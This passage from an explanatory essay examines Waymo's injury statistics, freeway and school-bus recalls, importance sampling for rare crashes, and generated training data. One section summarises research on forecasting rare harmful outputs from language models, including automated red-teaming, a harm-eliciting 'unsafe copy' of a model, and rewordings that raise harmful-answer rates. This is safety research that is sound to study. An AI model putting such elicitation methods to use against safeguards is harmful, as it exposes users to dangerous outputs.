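| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo is about 0.75 nines better than human drivers on all injuries and about 1.3 nines better on serious ones. The serious-injury figure is based on only three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

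Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe. They also weight the human rate towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For Waymo, they count every injury crash in which one of its cars hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the car was parked.

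The largest adjustment is for crashes that are never reported to police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and correcting for this raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without the correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Some correction is clearly right, since Waymo has to report even minor contact, but nobody knows whether the national estimate fits these cities. The serious-injury and airbag figures don't include this correction.

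A common objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies self-driving safety, has argued that Waymo should be compared with a careful and competent driver, not an average that includes drunk and distracted ones. Waymo agrees that such a benchmark would be valuable, but says nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Comparing Waymo only with newer cars makes little difference. In an insurance study over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models.

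Robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt, but this probably doesn't explain the drop in injury crashes. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the cities have almost no snow. These factors seem unlikely to erase an 82% reduction, but they could easily move the figure by several points. The exclusion of freeways is more serious, because the published comparison therefore provides no evidence about how safely Waymo drives on them.

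### Has the injury rate levelled off?

Waymo has published the reduction in injury crashes at several points. The last column of the table gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the number of Waymo crashes that each figure implies:

| Data through | Rider-only miles | Fewer injury crashes than the benchmark | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 7.1 million | 85% | 56–97% |
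| Mid-2024 | 22 million | 73% | 57–84% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% | 79–85% |

The 2023 figure came from only about three crashes and the 2024 figure from about 18, so the apparent dip and recovery could both be chance. The figure was also 82% in March 2026, at 220 million miles. A constant reduction of a little over 80% would fit all these results.

The average also depends on which cities it includes. Los Angeles now accounts for a quarter of the miles, and Waymo's injury rate there is only 65% below the benchmark, partly because human drivers in Los Angeles have fewer injury crashes per mile than those in San Francisco. In Phoenix and the Bay Area combined, where almost all of the first 7.1 million miles took place, the reduction in June 2026 was 85%, the same as in 2023. It stayed the same partly because San Francisco's share of the driving has grown, and the reduction is 90%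 there, compared with 71% in Phoenix.

A worked example on Waymo's data page puts airbag crashes 71% below the benchmark at 71.1 million miles, compared with 82% now, which suggests some improvement. But the example is meant to explain confidence intervals and may not follow the current method.

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections and two involving a single vehicle. Human drivers would have had about 404 and 72 over the same distance. But Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than human drivers would have had, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Another 23 were secondary crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, but it seems likely that in many of the rear-end crashes another driver hit the Waymo from behind. Some of those drivers may have been surprised by the Waymo braking when a human would not have.

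If Waymo could prevent none of these 111 crashes, its cars would still have an injury rate of about 0.4 per million miles with perfect software, 89% below the benchmark. Waymo would then already be close to the lowest possible rate, and even a large improvement in its software would barely reduce it. The injury rate has probably levelled off relative to human drivers, but this doesn't mean Waymo has stopped removing its own faults.

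### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths because it thinks its mileage is still too low for a meaningful comparison. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human fatality rate, according to RAND. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet passed 275 million rider-only miles in early July 2026.

In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. No software in the Waymo could have prevented this death, but it still counts in a comparison that ignores fault. With one death, RAND's requirement rises to 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach in spring 2027 at its June pace. At that pace, showing a death rate one-tenth of the human rate would take about 13 years without a death.

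RAND's figure for human drivers also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little. Many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles, and a single version would need well over a year to drive 275 million.

### Into the closed lanes

Freeway rides for the public began in November 2025, and Waymo's first recall over them came seven months later. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dates most steps of the repair. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for car safety.)

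On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into planned roadworks. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to make its cars more aware of planned closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, or both.

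Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car if it detected that the car might be in a construction zone.

This did not solve the problem, and eight more incidents involving closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the new recall filing that Waymo had updated the software again by 6 November to keep its cars away from closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off lanes on US Route 101 near Burlingame,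 south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The day after that, a Waymo drove onto a freeway shoulder to try to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November. The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been using them in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Waymo had finished the update for hand signals on 6 November, but on 30 November it was still working on a final remedy for closed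 lanes.

Press reports disagree about how many vehicles were recalled. The June filing and NHTSA's letter acknowledging it (NHTSA, 2026) both give 3,871, covering only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. The November recalls also cover the sixth generation, and Rivers gives a total of 4,488 vehicles for them. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one report gave 3,871 for November too, but this is probably the June number carried over.

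The two freeway recalls describe 24 incidents, 13 before the June fix and 11 after it. These counts don't show how much the fix helped, because Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage and the fleet was growing. The incidents also weren't independent. The first 13 happened on just three dates, because every car runs the same software and one confusing closure can cause the same error in each car that reaches it. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks. The spring record is therefore closer to three events than to 13 for estimating how often the software fails at a new kind of closure.

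### Fixing the known failure

Waymo started installing a fix 29 days after the May incidents. That is quick for software that controls a moving car, and AI-assisted engineering may have helped, although the filing doesn't describe the tools Waymo's engineers used. Finding the failure took much longer. The first entry in the filing came about five months after public freeway rides began. After the restart in June, the cars drove on freeways for another 14 weeks before the first of the October incidents.

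If AI had let Waymo's engineers produce the June fix instantly, the cars would have returned to the freeway 29 days sooner and perhaps met the October failures 29 days sooner. The time from the May incidents to the next known failure would then have been about 107 days instead of 136, a speed-up factor of about 1.3. Even this gain assumes that the same kind of roadworks would have been there a month earlier.

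In the simple model, engineers permanently remove each type of fault the first time it appears, which looks optimistic given Waymo's experience. In April the cars missed signs at ramps, and in May they drove between cones. An engineer would naturally class both as closed-lane failures, but they can have different causes, and fixing one then leaves the other in place. The public accounts don't make clear whether the autumn incidents were old faults that survived the June fix or new but related ones. Either way, Waymo knew that construction zones were a weakness and had worked on them for months, but it didn't know which layouts the cars would still fail to handle.

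Synthetic closures might have exposed some of those layouts earlier. Waymo has an AI simulator for producing rare scenes, the Waymo World Model, but someone still has to think of the right closure or get the simulator to produce it.

Waymo told Reuters that the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall involved no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It also describes recalls as a standard part of refining its technology. The lack of collisions is some reassurance, because the cars could still detect people and obstacles in lanes they should not have entered. But 11 incidents is a very small sample. Even if one in four such incidents led to a collision, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 11. The California DMV was concerned about the workers and equipment in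 those lanes, and a low injury rate on city streets does little to address that concern.

### A regression at the school bus

Waymo's school bus repairs followed a software release that it produced on 20 August 2025 and that most of the fleet had by mid-September. The release introduced a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, which Waymo meant as an improvement. But the new method interacted badly with an older feature that moves the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

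Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a school bus whose stop sign was still out. Engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and traced the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. These dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

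Engineers could identify the cause of this regression, and Waymo fixed it in eight weeks. But Austin school officials counted at least five cases of Waymo cars going past school buses after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened a review of whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete.

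Waymo drove far more after the fix than while the faulty release was in wide use, so the incident rate per mile could have fallen a good deal even though most of the incidents came later. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months. Waymo drove 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone, at least three times what it could have driven in those two months. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), and the review is not a finding of fault. The fix may also have removed the regression but left several older, rarer ways of misjudging a bus.

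### What happens when there is no fix yet

Waymo's earlier recalls covered fewer vehicles, mainly because its fleet was smaller. The vehicle counts in the first three rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 24E-013 (2024), 24E-049 (2024) and 25E-034 (2025), and the floodwater count comes from NHTSA (2026).

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
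| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a towed pickup truck | Software, December 2023 |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Software and maps, May–June 2024 |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Software, November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Software, November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into floodwater | Interim measures when filed |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software, June 2026 |
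| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, final remedy pending |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for hand signals | Software, November 2026 |

In five of the eight cases, Waymo had fixed the software before it filed the recall, once six months before. Writing and installing a fix does not appear to be the slow part when the failure is as specific as a towed truck or a chain across a driveway. Floodwater and closed lanes are harder because they take many forms, and in both cases Waymo first had to limit where or when its cars drive.

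Keeping the cars off the freeway prevents more entries into closed lanes, but it also stops the driving that would reveal the next kind of closure the software can't handle. California will lift its restriction only when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. Without driverless freeway miles, Waymo will have to show this with simulation, closed tracks and cars with a human ready to take the wheel.

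## Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Engineers can use simulation and closed tracks to estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic, even when crashes are too rare to wait for. The usual method is importance sampling, which simulates dangerous events more often than they really occur and then corrects the estimate for their true frequency. AI has made this practical for busy traffic, and researchers have begun to use related methods on language models.

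### Making danger common

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in front of a driverless car on one trip in 10,000, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of these cut-ins and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then one per million trips. Measuring that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes and therefore about 30 million simulated trips.

The simulation can instead make a dangerous cut-in happen on every second trip. The car then crashes on one trip in 200, so 30 crashes take only 6,000 trips. Cut-ins are now 5,000 times too common, so each crash gets a weight of 1/5,000, which is the real probability of a cut-in (0.0001) divided by the simulated one (0.5). The estimated rate is 30 × 1/5,000 ÷ 6,000, or one crash per million trips. This matches the earlier estimate but takes 1/5,000 as many trips.

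In general, the estimate from n simulated runs is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is everything the surrounding traffic does in run i, p is its probability in reality, q is its probability in the altered simulation, and I is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it didn't. When the other cars make many moves in a run, the weight p/q is the product of the ratios for all of them. The estimate is right on average as long as q is above zero wherever a crash is possible.

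With this method, the company doesn't have to wait for real crashes, but it still needs real driving to measure how often cut-ins happen. That takes much less driving, because 30 cut-ins turn up in about 300,000 trips, a hundredth of the number needed for 30 crashes. If the cut-in rate is wrong, the estimated crash rate is wrong by the same factor, however many simulations the company runs. For example, if cut-ins actually happen on one trip in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000, the car will crash five times as often as estimated.

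The estimate can also be badly wrong if the tester has misjudged what is dangerous. Suppose the car has a second fault that causes a crash on one ordinary trip in a million, with no cut-in involved. The true crash rate is now two per million trips. But only 3,000 of the 6,000 runs are ordinary trips, so there is a 99.7% chance that the fault never appears and the estimate is half what it should be. If the fault does appear, that one crash has a weight of about 2 and makes the estimate more than 150 times too high. These errors would average out if the test were repeated thousands of times, but a company will run it only a few times.

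### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Real traffic involves many cars moving at once, and nobody can list every dangerous combination by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to create dangerous situations in a highway simulation. Ten times a second, each simulated car makes one of 33 moves: 31 levels of braking or acceleration and a lane change to either side. The probabilities of these moves come from records of people driving in Michigan. A formula identifies the car that could most easily cause a crash, and the network sets the probability that this car makes the dangerous move. The other cars keep driving normally.

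The network learned by trial and error. It received a penalty for a run with a crash and no reward for a run without one, and the penalty grew with the crash's weight. Crashes with large weights make the estimate noisy, so the penalty favours traffic that produces those crashes more often, which lowers their weights. But most moments in traffic involve no danger, and they far outnumbered the few that the network could learn from. The team therefore deleted every moment in which other cars' moves made little difference to the risk of a crash within the next second or so, which removed over 99% of the data.

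When the network generated its own training data, it could avoid the penalty by never producing the heavily weighted crashes, and the estimated crash rate came out too low. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed 1% chance of a dangerous move.

For a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the trained traffic cut the number of runs needed from 190 million to 91,000, a factor of about 2,100. The simulated distance fell from about 47 million miles to 23,000. The reduction was about 2,400-fold at a busy roundabout in Germany and about 940-fold for 25-kilometre highway trips.

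To check the estimates, the team also ran the ordinary simulation 234 million times. The car's crash rate was about 20,000 times as high in the trained traffic, but after weighting, the crash rates and the mix of crash types and severities agreed with the ordinary simulation within the precision of the test. That precision was modest because the ordinary runs produced only about 37 crashes. Both simulations also used the same model of human driving, so the check shows that the weighting works but doesn't test whether the model resembles real traffic.

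The team then tested a real Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on two test tracks, a 4-kilometre highway loop and Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town. The surrounding traffic was simulated, so crashes did no damage. The team reached the same precision after 156 runs on the highway and 117 in the town, while ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs at each.

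The paper's largest saving, 100,000-fold, comes from these track tests, but it deserves less weight than the 1,000- to 2,400-fold savings in simulation. The team simplified the traffic model for the tracks because the realistic one would still have required around 10,000 laps. The Lincoln also received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the tests covered its decisions and steering but not whether its sensors would have noticed another car. A test that gives the car a correct list of its surroundings can't measure errors such as failing to recognise a construction zone.

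### The curse of rarity

The shortage of useful moments affects any network that learns from driving data. Liu and Feng called this the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), because dangerous events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most data contain almost no information about these events.

They also quantify the effect of rarity. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, which way to adjust its parameters. Suppose only a share 10^(−r) of the examples involve danger, and the rest contribute nothing to the estimate on average. Under a further simplifying assumption, the variance of the estimate is at least 10^r times what it would be if the calculation used only the dangerous examples. If one example in a million is dangerous, r is 6, and ordinary training needs about a million times as much data to get an equally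 precise estimate.

Each nine of reliability raises r by one. A safer car therefore produces fewer failures to learn from, which makes the next improvement harder even for a team with unlimited engineers. Liu and Feng argue that this happens whether or not the failures have a long tail, so it would slow learning even if only one kind of rare failure remained.

They propose three remedies: concentrating training on rare events, giving cars enough general reasoning that they need fewer examples, and preventing dangerous situations, for instance with roadside sensors that see around corners. Feng and colleagues took the first approach when they deleted the uneventful moments.

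### Do simulated crash rates match real ones?

The Michigan researchers have since simulated whole trips through Mcity. *TeraSim* (2025) used about 6,000 runs to estimate that a newer version of Autoware would crash 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, over 2,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the rate at 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or 1,000 times the human rate. The apparent improvement comes more from a change in the human benchmark, from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles, than from the lower figure for Autoware.

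The 2026 tests also found failures that nobody had listed in advance. For example, Autoware stopped for no good reason in certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. But Autoware crashes so often that measuring its crash rate hardly requires importance sampling, since 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would contain about 30 crashes. The method matters most for cars that crash no more often than human drivers, as was the case in simulated traffic for the cars in Feng and colleagues' highway tests.

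When simulated human drivers control every car in the Mcity simulator, they crash 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the real figure of 3.00. The researchers adjusted the simulator to produce this match, so it isn't strong evidence that the simulator is realistic. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring a nearby car for a while, through inattention, bad judgement or drowsiness. The researchers repeatedly raised or lowered these chances until the frequencies of different kinds of crash matched real statistics.

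A better test, which neither paper runs, would be to predict a driverless car's crash rate and compare the prediction with the car's record on the road. A simulator that fits crashes between human drivers could still be wrong about crashes with driverless cars, because people may drive differently around them or be surprised when they brake.

Even that comparison would be hard to make precise. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives a made-up example with 17 near misses in 500 road situations and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated situations. The road rate is about 1.5 times the simulated rate, but with so few events the true ratio could be from about 0.9 to 2.6. Crashes are much rarer than near misses, and confirming a simulated crash rate to within 30% would take about 30 real crashes, as many as it would take to measure the rate directly.

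Simulation can still save time, because a company could check its simulator occasionally and then use it for every release. In the earlier illustration, a nine took ten months, six of them spent waiting for exposure, so AI that made the engineering ten times faster sped up the whole process by a factor of only 1.6. Suppose three of those six months were spent finding failures and three showing that they had become rare. If a trusted simulator eliminated the second three, the nine would take 3.4 months, three of them spent finding failures, and the overall speed-up would be about 2.9.

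AI can also help find failures. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, used a model that interprets images and text to choose a plausible way for an ordinary traffic scene to lead to a crash. Their system then retrieves a similar real crash and uses it to guide simulated cars towards a collision. Older methods often produced cars that drove at the test vehicle without braking. The new simulated crashes include late braking, as real ones do, and the mix of crash types is closer to the real one. The team tested five driving programs on over 4,000 of these crashes and near-crashes, then used a language model to diagnose each program's weaknesses. This speeds up finding and diagnosing failures, but it doesn't measure how often they would happen per mile.

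Search cannot find a failure that the simulator cannot represent, and importance sampling gives such a failure no weight. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that a simulator can match overall traffic statistics and still miss deadly combinations, such as late braking on a slippery road in poor visibility. Feng and colleagues list six layers of a driving environment and say they mainly covered two, moving vehicles and the shape of the road. Roadworks belong to another layer, temporary changes to the road. A car with Waymo's closed-lane problem could therefore have an estimated crash rate of zero in their simulation.

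### Forecasting the worst query

Language models have a similar problem, because a developer might test a model on thousands of queries before release and users may then send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst of those queries from a small sample that had produced no failures.

A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of this on any one attempt the query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to follow a pattern as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

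−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the sample. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−8), and one in 1,000 is above 10^(−6). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the law predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should then exceed about 10^(−4.5), and one in a million about 10^(−2.5), or 0.3%. The form of the law comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

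To test this, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest among 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

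The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is more than you would expect from those percentages. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the misses were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error this large would make little practical difference, but it would matter a great deal for a risk near 1%. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but can miss other harmful answers. A smaller test sampled answers and counted any that contained a key word, and its forecasts were also accurate.

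### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Measuring a small elicitation probability by asking the same question repeatedly takes many answers, and importance sampling can reduce that number. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. They collected answers from the copy and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000.

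The saving is much smaller than in the driving tests, partly because the failures are less rare. The saving might grow for rarer failures, but the comparison used only 10,000 brute-force answers per query, too few to check estimates far below one in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the unsafe copy by sampling from the original model and shifting effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

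Angell and colleagues also found that these probabilities depend heavily on wording. They had a model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. In one case, the most dangerous rewording raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one phrasing may therefore be of little use in predicting what users will get. The team then estimated the risks of 30% of the rewordings and used those estimates to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But both groups probably included rewordings of the same requests, so this was an easier test than forecasting for new queries.

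AI can also help find the dangerous queries. In automated auditing, one model writes queries designed to make another misbehave, as Claude did for Jones and colleagues. They used their forecasts to choose between two auditors, a cheap model that could write many queries and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. The forecasts picked the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that usually won. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

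When an auditor finds one harmful answer, engineers have something to fix, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is not the same as estimating how likely it is. An auditor can spend its effort on strange queries that no user would send, or miss common ones.

### When the sample lacks a kind of query

Jones and colleagues assumed that users would send more queries of the same kinds as those in the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the Jones method on real user prompts flagged as toxic, measuring the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

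Schwarzer and Niekum show that this can happen when the sample lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query. The fitted line then describes only the common kinds, and a better forecasting formula can't help if common queries carry little information about rare ones. They propose retraining the model so that its worst failures fall where the forecast predicts. This reduced the forecast's squared error 14- to 60-fold in two artificial settings, a game in which users try to extract a password and a maze with traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the error about threefold. Training a model to score well on its own safety test carries some risk, so they recommend also checking it with measures not used in the training.

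Retraining still requires a sample that contains the dangerous kinds of query. If one kind makes up one query in 100,000, the rule of three implies that a sample needs about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including an example. After release, a chatbot that handles a billion queries a day receives that many in under half a minute. Before release, its developer has to rely on test users, queries sent to earlier models, or queries that another AI has made up.

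## Training on synthetic rare events

Driving software usually learns to handle a situation from many recorded examples, but rare situations supply very few. After engineers find a rare failure, they may have to wait for more examples before they can train the software to avoid it. Generative models can make those examples by producing new video and sensor data that resemble their training data, which could make repairs much faster. This could also prevent some failures before they occur on the road, if the generated data include events that the fleet has never encountered.

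### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated drives. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to what the car does. According to Waymo, most such simulators learn only from a company's own driving, so they have little basis for simulating events that the company's cars haven't encountered.

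Waymo started instead from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. These presumably include many floods, fires and animals that Waymo's cars have rarely or never met. But ordinary video doesn't record distances, which Waymo's cars measure with laser pulses, using a sensor called lidar. Waymo therefore trained the model further to produce lidar readings that match its camera images, in the format of Waymo's own sensors. The resulting simulator can give the driving software both camera images and lidar readings of an elephant, for example.

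Engineers can control a simulation by changing how the car drives, for example to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. Older simulators that reconstruct a scene from recordings break down when the car strays too far from the recorded route, but a generative model can fill in the missing views. Engineers can also rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users. They can type a description to change the weather or time of day in a recorded drive, or to create an entirely new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado and a pedestrian in a T. rex costume.

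The model can also take ordinary dashcam or phone footage and generate what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded in the same place. Waymo considers this its most realistic kind of simulation because it starts from a real event. It may also be the most useful kind for the long tail, because the world's dashcams cover far more miles than Waymo's fleet and record strange events that engineers would otherwise have to imagine.

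Waymo's announcement gives no figure for the simulator's effect on road failures, and Waymo does not appear to have published one since. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement also contains no benchmark results or outside evaluation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) cites the company's overall safety data in support of its approach to AI, but those data can't show how much the simulator contributed.

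One of the scenes in the announcement showed a suburban cul-de-sac under floodwater, with furniture floating in it. Waymo issued its floodwater recall three months later, so the ability to generate floods was not enough to make its cars avoid them. The recall doesn't show that training on generated floods fails, because Waymo may not have trained its cars on any, and a flooded road can look much less dramatic than a submerged suburb.

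### What a few hundred generated clips can do

Researchers have published results for smaller systems. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied trucks that haul large trees. From behind, the branches hide almost the whole truck, and a detector trained on 50,000 real clips found only 1.0% of these trucks. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of them. The researchers adapted their own driving world model with a few real clips, used it to generate 500 ten-second clips of such trucks, and added these to the training set. The retrained detector found 69.7% of the trucks, and its score on ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%.

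The gain is very large, but the test set had only 99 labelled boxes, of which the detector found one before and 69 after. These boxes probably show a handful of trucks repeatedly, and the result would mean less if some of the same trucks were in the clips used to adapt the generator. Cheng and colleagues also don't compare their detector with one trained repeatedly on the few real clips, so it is unclear how much of the gain required generated video. The detector still misses 30% of these trucks, so it has gained only about half a nine of reliability on them.

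Even so, waiting for real clips would have taken too long. At a rate of, say, four clips per 200,000 hours, collecting 500 would take 25 million hours of driving, or nearly 14 years for a fleet that records 5,000 hours a day. Generated clips eliminated that wait, but engineers still had to wait for the first few trucks to appear before they knew the problem existed.

In NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* project, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) used generated clips to improve a program that predicts the path a car should take. The program had trained on 135,000 real clips but was weak around pedestrians and cyclists and on sharp left turns. The team found about 600 more real training clips of these situations and generated about 3,000 variants of them in different weather. When the variants made up 2% of the training data, the error in the predicted path fell by 11% around pedestrians and cyclists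 and by 7% on sharp left turns, while the error across all driving rose by a negligible 0.3%. The comparison program apparently trained on the same 600 real clips, which would mean the generated variants caused the improvement. The error is the distance between the predicted path and the one a human driver took, so it doesn't show how often the car would crash.

A higher proportion of generated clips can make detection slightly worse. In another of the team's tests, on a public Waymo dataset, adding one generated clip for every two real ones raised a vehicle-detection score from 0.446 to 0.459. Adding one for every real clip lowered the score to 0.439, although the score in extreme weather still improved. The benefit also shrinks as real data accumulate. In fog, generated clips improved lane detection by 9.4% when the team had 2,000 real clips and by 2.4% when it had 20,000. A company with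 millions of recorded miles should therefore expect synthetic fog to help less than synthetic versions of events it has rarely recorded.

Some earlier gains may have come from extra training rather than from the synthetic data. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that existing methods often trained a detector on synthetic data and then on real data, giving it twice as much training as the baseline detector. When both detectors received equal training, the benefit of synthetic data almost disappeared. The paper's own method, Dream4Drive, still improved detection under equal training, with synthetic samples making up less than 2% of the data.

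Gains were smaller for roadside warnings than for the trucks. *SynthDrive* (2025) added about 60,000 synthetic A-frame signs and warning tripods, equal to about 20% of the real training data. This raised average precision on these rare categories by 3.5% and average recall by 4.0%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, tested something close to Waymo's dashcam conversion. They took front-camera videos of real rare events, generated the missing side and rear views, trained a driving model called Alpamayo R1 on the results, and let it drive in a simulator. With extra training on ordinary clips alone, the model scored 0.716 on rare scenes. Adding the rare events with generated views raised this to 0.748, and adding them with real views raised it to 0.764, so the generated views provided about two thirds of the benefit of real ones. Collisions fell from 11% of scenes to none in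 both cases, but the published averages imply that there were only 18 scenes, so this was a drop from two collisions to zero and could easily be chance. When Liu and colleagues added further rare clips from a Waymo dataset, the score did not rise further and there was one collision.

### Taking hurricanes out of the training data

In all of these studies, someone had recorded at least a few real examples of the rare event. It is harder to test whether a model can cope with events that nobody has recorded, but weather researchers can simulate that situation by deleting events from the record.

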